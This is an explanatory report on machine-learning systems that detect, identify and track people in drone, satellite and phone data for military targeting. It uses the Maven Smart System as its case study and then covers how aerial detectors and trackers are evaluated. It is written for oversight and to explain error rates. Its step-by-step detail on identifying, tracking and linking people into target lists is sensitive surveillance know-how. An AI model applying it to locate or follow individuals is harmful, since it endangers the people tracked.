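# Machine learning that identifies people, their movements and their contacts in surveillance data, and its oversight in military targeting

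## What these systems do and what "without human intervention" means

Machine-learning systems for surveillance analysis search video, images and communications data for people and vehicles, follow their movements, recognise individuals, infer who is in contact with whom and rank the results. Armed forces use them to decide what to watch and, in some cases, whom or what to attack. Engineers train such a system on examples before it is deployed. Once it is deployed, nobody needs to label new images or pick out the interesting ones, and in this sense it works "without human intervention". In the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons, the same phrase refers to an attack that no person approves. Public discussion often confuses the two meanings, although a system can analyse data with no human help while people still make every decision to use force.

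### The data

Drones such as the American Predator and Reaper carry a camera that films one small patch of ground at about 30 frames a second. Wide-area aerial cameras film a whole town at a lower frame rate. Satellites photograph even larger areas, but each one can usually photograph a place only when it passes overhead. Fixed cameras on streets and at checkpoints can record faces from close by. A phone's connections to nearby masts give its rough position over time, and call records list which number contacted which, when and for how long, but not what was said.

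Each source has gaps that another can fill, so developers combine them. Aerial video may show a car leaving a house but not who is driving, while a call record shows that two numbers were in contact but not who held the phones. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a platform from the software company Palantir that brings together satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data, with separate models for pictures and text. The paper also lists telephone calls, radio broadcasts and emails among the material that deep learning can process. However, if an analyst or a program attributes a phone to the wrong person when combining sources, everything the phone did becomes part of that person's record.

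### Why collection outgrew human viewing

Gorgon Stare, a camera system that the US Air Force mounts on Reaper drones, is the best-known case of wide-area imagery. Its first version entered service in March 2011 and, according to FlightGlobal, covered 16 square kilometres at once. Lieutenant General Larry James, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, said this was enough for "an entire village or a small town", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A second version became operational in 2014. It combines images from 368 five-megapixel cameras into one frame of about 1.8 billion pixels, 12 times a second, and covers up to 100 square kilometres.

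Accounts of the system sometimes combine details of the two versions. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, a research survey by Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025), attributes the 1.8 billion pixels to the 2011 project. The difference affects what an archive of such footage can contain, because the earlier camera covered less than a sixth of the area and, at 2 frames a second, recorded images far less often.

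The pixel count also limits what the later camera can show. If 1.8 billion pixels are spread evenly over 100 square kilometres, each covers a square of ground about 24 centimetres across. Nguyen and colleagues give a finer figure of 15 centimetres. At either resolution, a person seen from above is only a few pixels wide. That may be enough to notice that someone is walking, but it cannot show a face, so the person's name has to come from another source.

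Human analysts could not keep up with this much video. In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), Lance Menthe and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, counted up to 30 video analysts for each round-the-clock patrol by a drone with one narrow camera, allowing for shifts, leave and illness. They cited a projection that the number of such camera views could grow from under 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015, because one aircraft with the later wide-area camera could supply 65 views. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward an Unblinking Eye* (2012) quotes the RAND team's result from multiplying views by analysts per view, which was up to 117,000 people, or one-third of the active-duty Air Force.

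The RAND team offered the sum as a warning against staffing the new cameras like the old ones. In *Focusing ISR*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, James put the workforce at roughly 6,000 analysts and the need at more than 100,000. Even with that many analysts, most of what the camera recorded would have had no live viewer, because Air Force plans at the time provided for sending them only cut-out views in near real time, not the full image. The RAND team suggested software that would alert an analyst when something deserved a look. The US Department of Defense later pursued machine analysis of drone video through Project Maven, which it began in 2017. The cameras' pixel counts have meanwhile kept growing, and the manufacturer SNC now advertises 8.1 billion pixels on its page *Gorgon Stare Benefits & Features*.

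### How a network learns, and what a threshold does

This software is usually a neural network, a long series of simple calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network is trained on labelled examples. In VisDrone, a public collection of drone footage, the labels are about 2.6 million marks, mostly boxes, around pedestrians, cars, bicycles and other objects. The network receives an image and outputs its own boxes, which are nearly random at first. The training program calculates how far these are from the labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the boxes mostly match the labels.

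Engineers then usually freeze the weights and run the network on images that nobody has labelled. Each output is a detection, a report that an object of a given class is at a given place, with a score. The people who chose the training images, decided which classes exist and drew the boxes still influence these detections, even though they are no longer involved. Their omissions also affect the results, so good results on clear daytime footage do not show that the network will work in dust, in smoke or at night.

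Recognising a particular person calls for a different kind of output. It would be impractical to train a network afresh for every new name on a watch list, so engineers train it to turn each face, body or walk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Real embeddings often contain several hundred numbers, but two are enough to show the principle. Suppose a stored photograph has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a new image has (0.6, 0.8). A common measure of similarity multiplies the numbers position by position and adds the products:

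0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

A third image with the embedding (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0 to the stored photograph. The highest possible value here is 1. The first pair's similarity establishes only that the two lists are close, not that the images show the same person.

Someone must therefore set a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. The pair above counts as a match at a threshold of 0.90 but not at 0.97, even though the pictures and the network are the same. A lower threshold finds more of the people sought but also wrongly reports more of everyone else. When the scores of these two groups overlap, as they generally do in surveillance imagery, no threshold avoids both missed matches and false ones. Choosing a threshold means deciding which mistakes to accept, and that decision deserves the attention of commanders and lawyers as well as engineers.

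### From a moving object to a decision

A system that nominates people as possible targets may work in six steps. A model detects a vehicle in one frame. Software joins detections from successive frames into a track and computes its speed and direction. The system links the track to a person by matching it with a face, a phone or a known address. It then infers ties to other people from repeated meetings or calls. Another model combines each person's ties, places and habits into a score and ranks people by it. Finally, a reviewer accepts or rejects the nomination.

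The idea of combining these steps dates back to at least 2013, when Cordova, Millard and colleagues grouped tools to detect, identify and track people and vehicles and to characterise relationships in *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*. Some systems leave out steps, and some run them in a different order, for instance by starting from a phone number and then looking for the vehicle.

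Errors in earlier steps carry through to later ones. If two cars pass under a bridge and the software swaps their tracks, the identity, ties and score all attach to the wrong driver, and nothing in the ranking step would reveal the swap. If each of the five machine steps were correct nine times in ten and their errors were independent, all five would be correct in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). Real errors are seldom independent, so the true figure may be higher or lower, but a good test result for one step does not replace a test of the whole system.

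### Analysis and approval

People may take no part in analysing the data (the steps from detection to ranking), in approving the use of force, or in both. When analysts watch a remotely operated drone's video and an officer orders the strike, people do both. When software nominates a target and an officer approves it, a machine does the analysis and a person gives the approval. A warship's anti-missile defence, once switched on, may operate without a person doing either.

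A weapon can be autonomous without using machine learning. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that air-defence systems can be autonomous weapons although they generally run on simple rules. The ICRC uses "without human intervention" to mean that a person activates the weapon, which then uses its sensors to match objects against a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a military vehicle, and applies force. The user may not know which object it will hit, or when.

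States have been negotiating similar language at the United Nations, in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in to perform any of those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon still fits this description if a human operator set the parameters of the target. Earlier human choices therefore do not count as intervention in an attack, just as labelling training images does not count as human analysis of the video a system later processes.

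A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. The ICRC does not class such software as an autonomous weapon when a person makes the decision, and the US Department of Defense's definition, as Sowemimo (2026) reads it, also excludes decision support. Most of the systems that rank people or nominate targets are decision-support systems, so they fall largely outside the talks on autonomous weapons. Those talks have produced no binding rules. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the CCW review conference of November 2026 agreed only to continue work for another two years.

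Researchers dispute how much protection the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support systems offers. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision support systems can be used in several. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, whereas a false nomination by a decision support system does harm only if a person acts on it. But the difference shrinks if that person merely passes the recommendation on. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, makes this a practical concern.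 Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) also questions whether human authorisation should count as the central safeguard.

The ICRC accepts that careful use of decision support could reduce civilian harm, for example by gathering information on where civilians are or by recommending a means of attack that endangers fewer of them. It also warns that software cannot fix an unlawful targeting policy and will only apply it faster and more widely. A human's final approval therefore determines which legal category a system belongs to, but judging the quality of its nominations requires counting its errors.

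### Counting errors

To use invented figures, suppose a system searches 100,000 people for members of an armed group, and 100 of those people are members. The base rate, which is the share of people searched who are members, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that the system flags 90% of members and 1% of everyone else.

| | Member | Not a member | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
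| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The 999 people wrongly flagged are false positives, and the 10 members whom the system missed are false negatives. The false-positive rate, the share of non-members who are flagged, is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. So about eleven of every twelve people this system flags are not members, even though its false-positive rate is only 1%. A briefing that gives only one of these figures can mislead badly.

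Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The system above classifies 99% of people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99.9% of them.

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *h* for the share of members flagged and *f* for the false-positive rate, is:

precision = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If 10% of the people searched were members, the same system would have a precision of about 91%. A test on a sample with a high proportion of members can therefore show high precision, even though precision would be much lower when operators search a whole city. If operators raised the threshold so that the system flagged 70% of members and 0.1% of others, it would flag about 170 people, of whom 70 were members. Precision would rise to 41%, but the system would miss 30 members instead of 10.

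A reviewer can reduce mistakes that lead to harm only by rejecting false nominations. If all 1,089 flagged people became nominations and reviewers rejected four-fifths of the false ones, about 200 false nominations would still pass review.

These calculations also require knowing who the members are. Labels provide this information in a test, but in a war it is often missing, and a strike may destroy the evidence that would have supplied it. Membership, however the labellers defined it, also does not settle whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC observes that the signs of a person's status, such as surrender, injury or direct participation in hostilities, depend heavily on context and can change quickly. A score computed days earlier is therefore a poor guide to that status.

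### Who has to judge, and when

People remain responsible for these judgements. The ICRC wrote in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. Different people make the judgements at different times and with different evidence. Testers work with labelled data before deployment and can measure error rates at a stated threshold. Legal advisers need those results when they review the system, and before a particular attack they need to know whether conditions still resemble the test. Commanders decide where to use the system, for which purpose and at what threshold, and must be ready to stop using it. The reviewer sees one nomination at a time and may not know the overall error rate.

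Legislators usually deal with these systems at a distance, when they vote on funding or rules, and they depend on what the armed forces choose to disclose. Investigators come last, and they can reconstruct how a person came to be on a list only if the operators kept the original data, the model version, the score and the threshold in force at the time.

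## Establishing which steps the machine performs: the Maven Smart System

Anyone who has to judge such a system, before its purchase or after a strike, should begin by writing down what software does at each step, what people do, and on what data. Without that record, nobody can test a claim such as "a human makes the decision". The human may have decided whether to bomb a truck, or only whether a blurred shape was a truck. Five questions apply at each step:

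- Where do the data come from, and how old are they?
- Which version of the model processes them?
- What threshold is in force, and who can change it?
- Who sees the output?
- Who can stop the process at this point?

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, is a useful case because officials, suppliers and reporters have described it in some detail. Their accounts answer only some of these questions.

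### From drone video to a command platform

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Palantir then became the main industry partner. By May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

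Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, wanted more than video analysis. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that he tried to bypass the intelligence organisations and deliver AI directly to the officers who run operations. The Maven Smart System does this, which saves time but may also have removed a handover at which a second group of people could have caught a mistake.

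All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each region or function, now use Maven. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and was spreading to logistics, readiness and budgets. A clerk tracking spare parts and an officer choosing targets may both count as Maven users, so an overseer has to ask which functions a given unit uses.

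### The models and the platform that displays them

"Maven" can mean the whole Pentagon programme, which is how CSIS uses the word, or just the Maven Smart System. The programme includes models that detect objects in images, and the Maven Smart System is the platform that displays those detections on a map alongside other data. Manson told Democracy Now! that Palantir makes the platform, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others make the detection models.

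Responsibility inside the government has also been divided. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, handled the detection models, while Stanley's office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered Stanley's office to take over all oversight of the platform. NGA still runs a separate offshoot of Maven, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

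Detections can also move between systems. NGA shares models and detections with military partners "for use in their existing tools", according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Palantir has described bringing detections from an outside company's AI into the Maven Smart System. A report that "Maven found the target" therefore doesn't identify which model made the detection or which screen someone saw it on, and an investigator would need to know both.

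The same confusion affects the count of users. In May 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, who reached it through more than 35 separate tools, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). CSIS treats 20,000 as the number of Maven Smart System users and infers about 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim that users double every six months. But at the end of March 2026 Manson put the number of accounts at just over 25,000, so the estimate of 80,000 is doubtful.

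### The data and their age

US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version of the platform in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data available for targeting include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Cukor has said that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

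The sources shown together on one map can differ in age. Stanley says commanders who once waited hours for a new satellite image now receive one within minutes, with detections already marked. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h can still be 8 km away ten minutes after the image was taken. A building's use can also change, and the map may show a new image beside a years-old record of what the building is for. Press reports attribute the strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, to out-of-date intelligence.

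Each source therefore needs its own date. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of the 179 sources, and it is unclear whether a user who selects a target sees how old each piece of information is.

### The model version and its threshold

In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth described how people train the models and NGA then runs the collected data through them to produce detections. The meaning of a detection box depends on the model version. Manson recounts that at one early stage Microsoft gave up on finer categories and kept only people and vehicles. Boxes from that version could not distinguish adults from children or fighters from civilians. She adds that the models later improved, notably while the United States was helping Ukraine find Russian equipment.

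NGA has begun to accredit models. In Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*, Whitworth described accreditation as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's development and testing. An overseer would still have to find out whether a particular unit was running the accredited version. NGA's authority over other organisations is also limited. Whitworth said in AFCEA's *Terabytes From Space* that by law it has "only a coordination responsibility" for AI standards in this field. Hvylya's *From skeptic to true believer*, a second-hand summary of Manson's book, reports that two models had been accredited for targeting by November 2025. It is not publicly known whether either marked targets in Iran.

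Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir seems to have disclosed the threshold scores at which the models report an object, or who may change them during an operation. It is also unclear whether users see a detection's score. If they do not, a commander who lowered the threshold to find more missile launchers would add weaker detections to the map that looked the same as the strong ones.

### From a yellow box to a strike order

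In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a yellow box marks a detected object, and a user can go from detection to a strike without leaving the platform. The table lists the steps in this process, mostly as CSIS describes them.

| Step | What software does | What people do | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Marks an object with a box | Nothing while the model runs | Model version and threshold in a given operation |
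| Check the label | Displays the box beside other data | Analysts confirm or correct it | Whether every box needs a check, and how many fail |
| Choose a weapon | Ranks available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | A user picks one | Whether the ranking takes account of civilians nearby |
| Order the strike | Transmits the order | A user gives it | Whether the software requires a second approval |
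| Assess the result | Displays new video or images | A user judges the damage | Whether reports of errors reach the model's developers |

Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, but could now identify a target, choose a course of action and carry it out "all from one system" (quoted in Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). By 2023, Maven could already send fire missions directly to the Army's artillery command software, and it did so from Qatar during real operations, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

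Confirming a label and ordering a strike are separate human steps that are easily confused. An analyst who confirms a label agrees that the box contains, say, a missile launcher. An officer who orders a strike must decide whether attacking that launcher is lawful and worthwhile, which requires information the image may not contain. Stanley has said that a human always analyses the situation and applies "context, and legal intent". That assurance does not specify who does this, at which step, or whether one person may do both jobs.

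A user can decline to order a single strike, but if a model repeatedly mistakes water tankers for fuel tankers, someone must be able to withdraw it from every command at once. The public accounts do not identify anyone with that power. Because the models and the platform come from different suppliers and have had different government managers, withdrawing a model might require several organisations to act together.

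### What language models added

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on huge amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. Palantir connects such models to the Maven Smart System through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS reviewed Palantir documents that describe tools for analysing uploaded files, building interactive assistants and creating small programs without writing code. Another tool helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

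Some reported uses come closer to choosing targets. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that a language model can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. It can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft courses of action. According to Klare, commanders can ask the combined system for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and have it rank the targets by strategic importance. After an attack, it can review damage reports and produce new lists.

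These accounts differ in strength. The Palantir documents establish which tools exist, while the 2023 demonstration, in which an assistant proposed battle plans, illustrated planned features. How often staff in Iran relied on a language model's ranking of targets is unknown. If they did, the model was performing the ranking step, and the overseer needs a different record for that step than for detection. A detection comes with a score that testers can compare with labelled images, but a ranked list written by a language model usually has no such score and may change with the wording of the request. Investigators would need the request, the documents supplied with it, the full answer and the model's version.

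The Pentagon has released figures on how much the platform is used, measured in tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. In a sworn statement of June 2026, Stanley said that use on the top-secret network was nearly two billion tokens a day, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that daily use reached about 20 billion tokens at one point during the war. Targeting can't be distinguished from office work in these totals, because summarizing fuel supplies uses tokens just as listing targets does.

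### The dispute with Anthropic and the current suppliers

The first of these models in the Maven Smart System was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and the Pentagon signed its own contract with Anthropic in July 2025. When the two sides renegotiated in 2026, the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "any lawful use". It also wanted to remove terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", which obliges suppliers to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. President Trump gave all federal agencies six months to stop using Claude.

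Anthropic challenged the label in court. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that in late March a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction ordering the government to withdraw the label while the case continued. By June CSIS described the company's results in court as mixed.

The dispute was over whether the supplier, through its contract, or the government, within the law, may limit how a model is used. Anthropic's two restrictions would have had little effect on the steps in the table above, because neither obviously forbids ranking targets abroad for a person to approve. Manson reports that Central Command used both computer vision and Claude in the Iran war. An overseer should therefore not assume that a supplier's ban on autonomous weapons also limits decision support.

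It is unclear even which model the platform used at the start of that war. In his sworn statement, Stanley cites the platform's role in striking 2,000 targets in the first four days as a testament to the efficiency made possible by Grok Gov, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Yet Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, has said that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on other models on classified systems. Stanley did not explain what Grok did. He also made the statement in support of a government motion to dismiss a lawsuit over the power plant that serves xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress the company's importance. The two officials' accounts are hard to reconcile, though Grok may have been running alongside the other vendor's model.

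Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS on 11 October 2026 that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Clubic reports that he listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose public weights let customers run them on their own computers. The evidence is strongest for xAI, because Stanley's statement places Grok Gov inside the Maven Smart System and lists targeting among its uses. The claim that the others serve Maven rests mainly on Sankar, whose company sells the platform. OpenAI and Google have agreements covering classified networks and also supply GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon portal, but neither fact shows which model answers a Maven user's request.

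Sankar said in an interview that Palantir still works with Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). This is consistent with his account of the Pentagon, since Palantir has other customers.

### Intelligence products that no person has touched

Outside the Maven Smart System, NGA has gone further in taking people out of the analysis. In June 2025 Whitworth said the agency was putting a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT", on intelligence products made by AI. (GEOINT is intelligence from imagery and maps.) The label means that a product "has not been touched by human hands". He thought it important for combat commanders, the Secretary of Defense and the President to know this (Freedberg, 2025).

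Press accounts from September 2025 say Whitworth predicted that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. No speech or agency document containing that forecast has come to light, nor has any official confirmation that the deliveries began on time. The forecast is puzzling because, by his own account, NGA was already issuing products untouched by humans a year earlier. He may have meant reports written by language models rather than automatically marked images.

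His successor, Lieutenant General Bredenkamp, gave Congress a more modest account in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (2026), writing that analysts use computer vision such as Maven's to detect objects so that they can sort and exploit imagery quickly. Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026) reported that the agency's plan for becoming an "AI first organization" was still to come in May 2026. Neither source rules out that fully automatic products have become common. For overseers, it matters in practice whether the label stays with the information, because if a user copies a machine-generated location into a target file without the label, the next reader may assume that an analyst has checked it.

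### What the speed claims measure

The best-known productivity figure comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The quoted passage does not define performance or give either group's rate of wrong targets, and an exercise cannot reproduce all the uncertainty of a war. The figure is evidence that fewer people can process targets as quickly, but it does not establish that they choose targets as well.

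The second figure is the more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform, but Manson told Democracy Now! that the number is "not exclusively down to AI". The supply of aircraft and munitions also limits the pace of strikes, and planners can choose many of a war's opening targets in advance. The later totals would be consistent with targets chosen that way. If Stanley's figure of 2,000 targets in four days covers the same strikes, about half of them fell on the first day. Over the full 38 days, US forces struck 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. A count of strikes does not measure how many of those targets software found, or how long anyone spent checking them.

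Sankar has given two comparisons of planning time, and they do not match. In March 2026 he said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in Iran one person planned twice as many in two weeks. In October he said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, the older method took at least 52,000 hours of work per 1,000 targets in the first version and 4,000 in the second. The newer method took 40 hours in the first and 4 in the second. He may have been describing different kinds of planning. Before using either comparison, an official should ask which tasks the hours cover and whether they include checking each target.

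## Testing whether moving people and vehicles are found and followed

Testers can check whether software marks the right objects by filming a place where they know what is present and comparing the software's output with what was there. They need to test detections and tracks separately, because a system can find every car in every frame and still mix up which car is which.

### From a frame to a set of boxes

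An aerial camera moves as it films, so software usually begins by removing the camera's own motion. *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (2026) describes a method that follows selected points, such as the corners of roofs, from one frame to the next. The program then computes the single geometric transformation that best accounts for their movement and warps the frame so that the ground lines up again, after which anything that still moves is probably an object.

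Small errors matter at this stage. At an altitude of 7 kilometres, a camera that turns by one hundredth of a degree shifts its view of the ground by about 1.2 metres, further than a person walks in half a second. This type of transformation also treats the ground as flat, so tall buildings can appear to slide as the aircraft passes. *JitTrack* (2026) warns that compensation may become unreliable when the camera moves quickly or irregularly. When compensation fails, all the parked cars on a street can seem to drift in the same direction.

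The detector then searches each frame for objects. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that might contain something and then classifies each region and adjusts its edges. A one-stage detector, such as YOLO, does both at once and runs faster. According to Nguyen and colleagues, multi-stage detectors tend to miss more objects, and one-stage detectors tend to produce more boxes of lower quality.

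Both types often draw several boxes around one object. A clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box that overlaps it too much. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes measure 10 by 10 pixels and one lies 2 pixels to the side of the other, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their overlap is 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring one even if the boxes contain two different people, so a parent leading a child by the hand may appear as one person.

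Newer detectors of the DETR family don't need this step, because their training penalises them for reporting an object twice. But they consider only a limited number of candidate boxes. *LiG-DETR* (2026) points out that a fixed number may be too small for a dense scene, and its detector adjusts the number to each image. The evaluation in *FSDC-DETR* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows at most 300 detections per image. Before filming a crowded market, a tester should find out how many objects the detector can report.

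### Average precision

Testers usually count a detector's box as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled box by at least a set amount, often 0.5. They then rank all boxes by score and calculate average precision (AP), which summarises the results over every possible score threshold. Suppose a set of images contains four pedestrians and the detector produces five boxes. From highest score to lowest, they are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The missed pedestrian counts as zero, so AP is the average of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0, or about 0.69.

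AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69

Benchmarks use a slightly refined version of this calculation and average the result over all classes of object. Most also average over ten overlap requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95. An AP of 37% therefore doesn't mean that the detector finds 37% of objects or that 37% of its boxes are right. A commander who wants to know how many trucks the system will miss needs the share it finds at the threshold in use, along with the number of false alarms.

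The overlap rule penalizes position errors more heavily for small objects. A 10-by-10 box that is 2 pixels too far right and 2 pixels too low overlaps its label by only 0.47 and counts as wrong. The same shift leaves a 50-by-50 box with an overlap of 0.85. The detector in *FSDC-DETR* scores 31.1% over the ten overlap requirements but 52.3% when the requirement is only 0.5. *DPNet* (2025), which concerns tiny objects, uses 0.5 on the grounds that finding the object matters more than locating it exactly. That is reasonable if the box only alerts an analyst, but software that computes direction from the boxes needs accurate positions.

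### How much accuracy is lost from the air

VisDrone, the drone collection described earlier, shows mostly urban scenes from heights of 30 to 100 metres. Another collection, TinyPerson, shows people from further away, many of them on crowded beaches. *Local Information Matters* (2025) reports that 73% of the people in TinyPerson are smaller than 20 pixels. Nguyen and colleagues found that the detector Cascade R-CNN scored about 50% lower on VisDrone than on ground-level photographs, and that another detector, Faster R-CNN, scored about 30% lower on TinyPerson. Researchers have since developed better detectors, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

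The detector in *LiG-DETR*, published in October 2026, reaches an average precision (AP) of 37.1% on VisDrone's validation images, compared with 29.4% for the detector it builds on. It cuts each image into pieces and enlarges them before analysis so that small objects keep more detail, but speed falls from about 52 to 18 frames a second on the same graphics card. The score also varies widely by class, from 64.4% for cars to 34.9% for pedestrians and 20.2% for bicycles. A system that follows a car well may therefore miss the people walking beside it, whom an officer checking for civilians needs to know about.

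It is unclear which detector is currently best. *LiG-DETR* places its rival Dome-DETR 6.7 points behind, but the class scores it lists for Dome-DETR average 36.0%, which would make the gap about one point. *DroneFINE* (2026) starts from a baseline that already scores 37.1% on VisDrone and claims a gain of 2.3 points over the previous best. The 31.1% in *FSDC-DETR* is not comparable because it comes from VisDrone's test images rather than its validation images. *LiG-DETR* tested a smaller version of that detector on the validation images, at a lower resolution, and reports a score of 23.0%. Buyers should ask which images, model size and resolution produced a benchmark score.

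Models small enough to run on a drone can do far worse. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026) classifies about 31% of the objects in VisDrone's validation images as very small. An extra high-resolution branch raised a lightweight model's AP on these objects from 1.0% to 2.1%, which a supplier could truthfully advertise as a doubling of accuracy even though the score was still very low.

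VisDrone is also an easy test for cameras that fly much higher. A person in VisDrone covers about 900 pixels on average, or roughly 30 by 30, according to Nguyen and colleagues' figures. At 15 centimetres per pixel, a person seen from directly above is about three pixels across. Objects in AI-TOD-v2, a collection of aerial images, are closer to that size, averaging 12.7 pixels. The detector in *LiG-DETR* scores 34.5% for vehicles and 22.3% for people on AI-TOD-v2. TinyPerson has a separate size band for people of 2 to 8 pixels, and testers of a wide-area system should ask for the score in that band.

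### Joining detections into a track

Tracking software stores an estimate of each object's position and velocity, together with the uncertainty of both. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, a method that alternates between predicting and correcting. It predicts the next position by adding the distance the object should have travelled. When a new detection arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it. If *p* is the typical error of the prediction and *d* that of the detection, the fraction of the way is:

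weight = *p*² / (*p*² + *d*²)

Suppose the filter predicts that a walker is 104.7 pixels along a road, with a typical error of 1 pixel, and the detector measures 107, with a typical error of 2. The detection gets a weight of 1/5, so the new estimate is about 105.2. If the walker had been out of sight and the prediction's typical error had grown to 4 pixels, the weight would be 16/20 and the estimate would be about 106.5.

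Before making the correction, the software must match detections to tracks. It scores each possible pair, for example by the distance between the predicted and detected positions, and chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total. Suppose track A is 2 pixels from detection 1 and 3 from detection 2, while track B is 3 from detection 1 and 7 from detection 2. Matching A to its nearest detection gives a total of 9. The other pairing gives 6, so the software chooses it, although it may still be wrong. Many trackers also compare appearance, using embeddings, but a person three pixels wide provides little visual detail to compare.

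A detection that fits no existing track may start a new one. Trackers often wait for several detections in a row before confirming the new track, which removes intermittent false alarms but not persistent ones. In an example from *DroneFINE*, the baseline detector labels dumpsters as cars, and it is likely to make the same mistake in the next frame.

When an object passes under trees or a bridge, the tracker continues to predict its position for a limited time. If a car travelling at about 50 km/h disappears for five seconds, and its speed may have differed by 10 km/h in either direction, it could emerge up to 14 metres ahead of or behind the predicted position. That 28-metre stretch of road has room for several cars. If the tracker stops predicting too early, it records one journey as two, and if it continues too long, it may attach the track to a different car.

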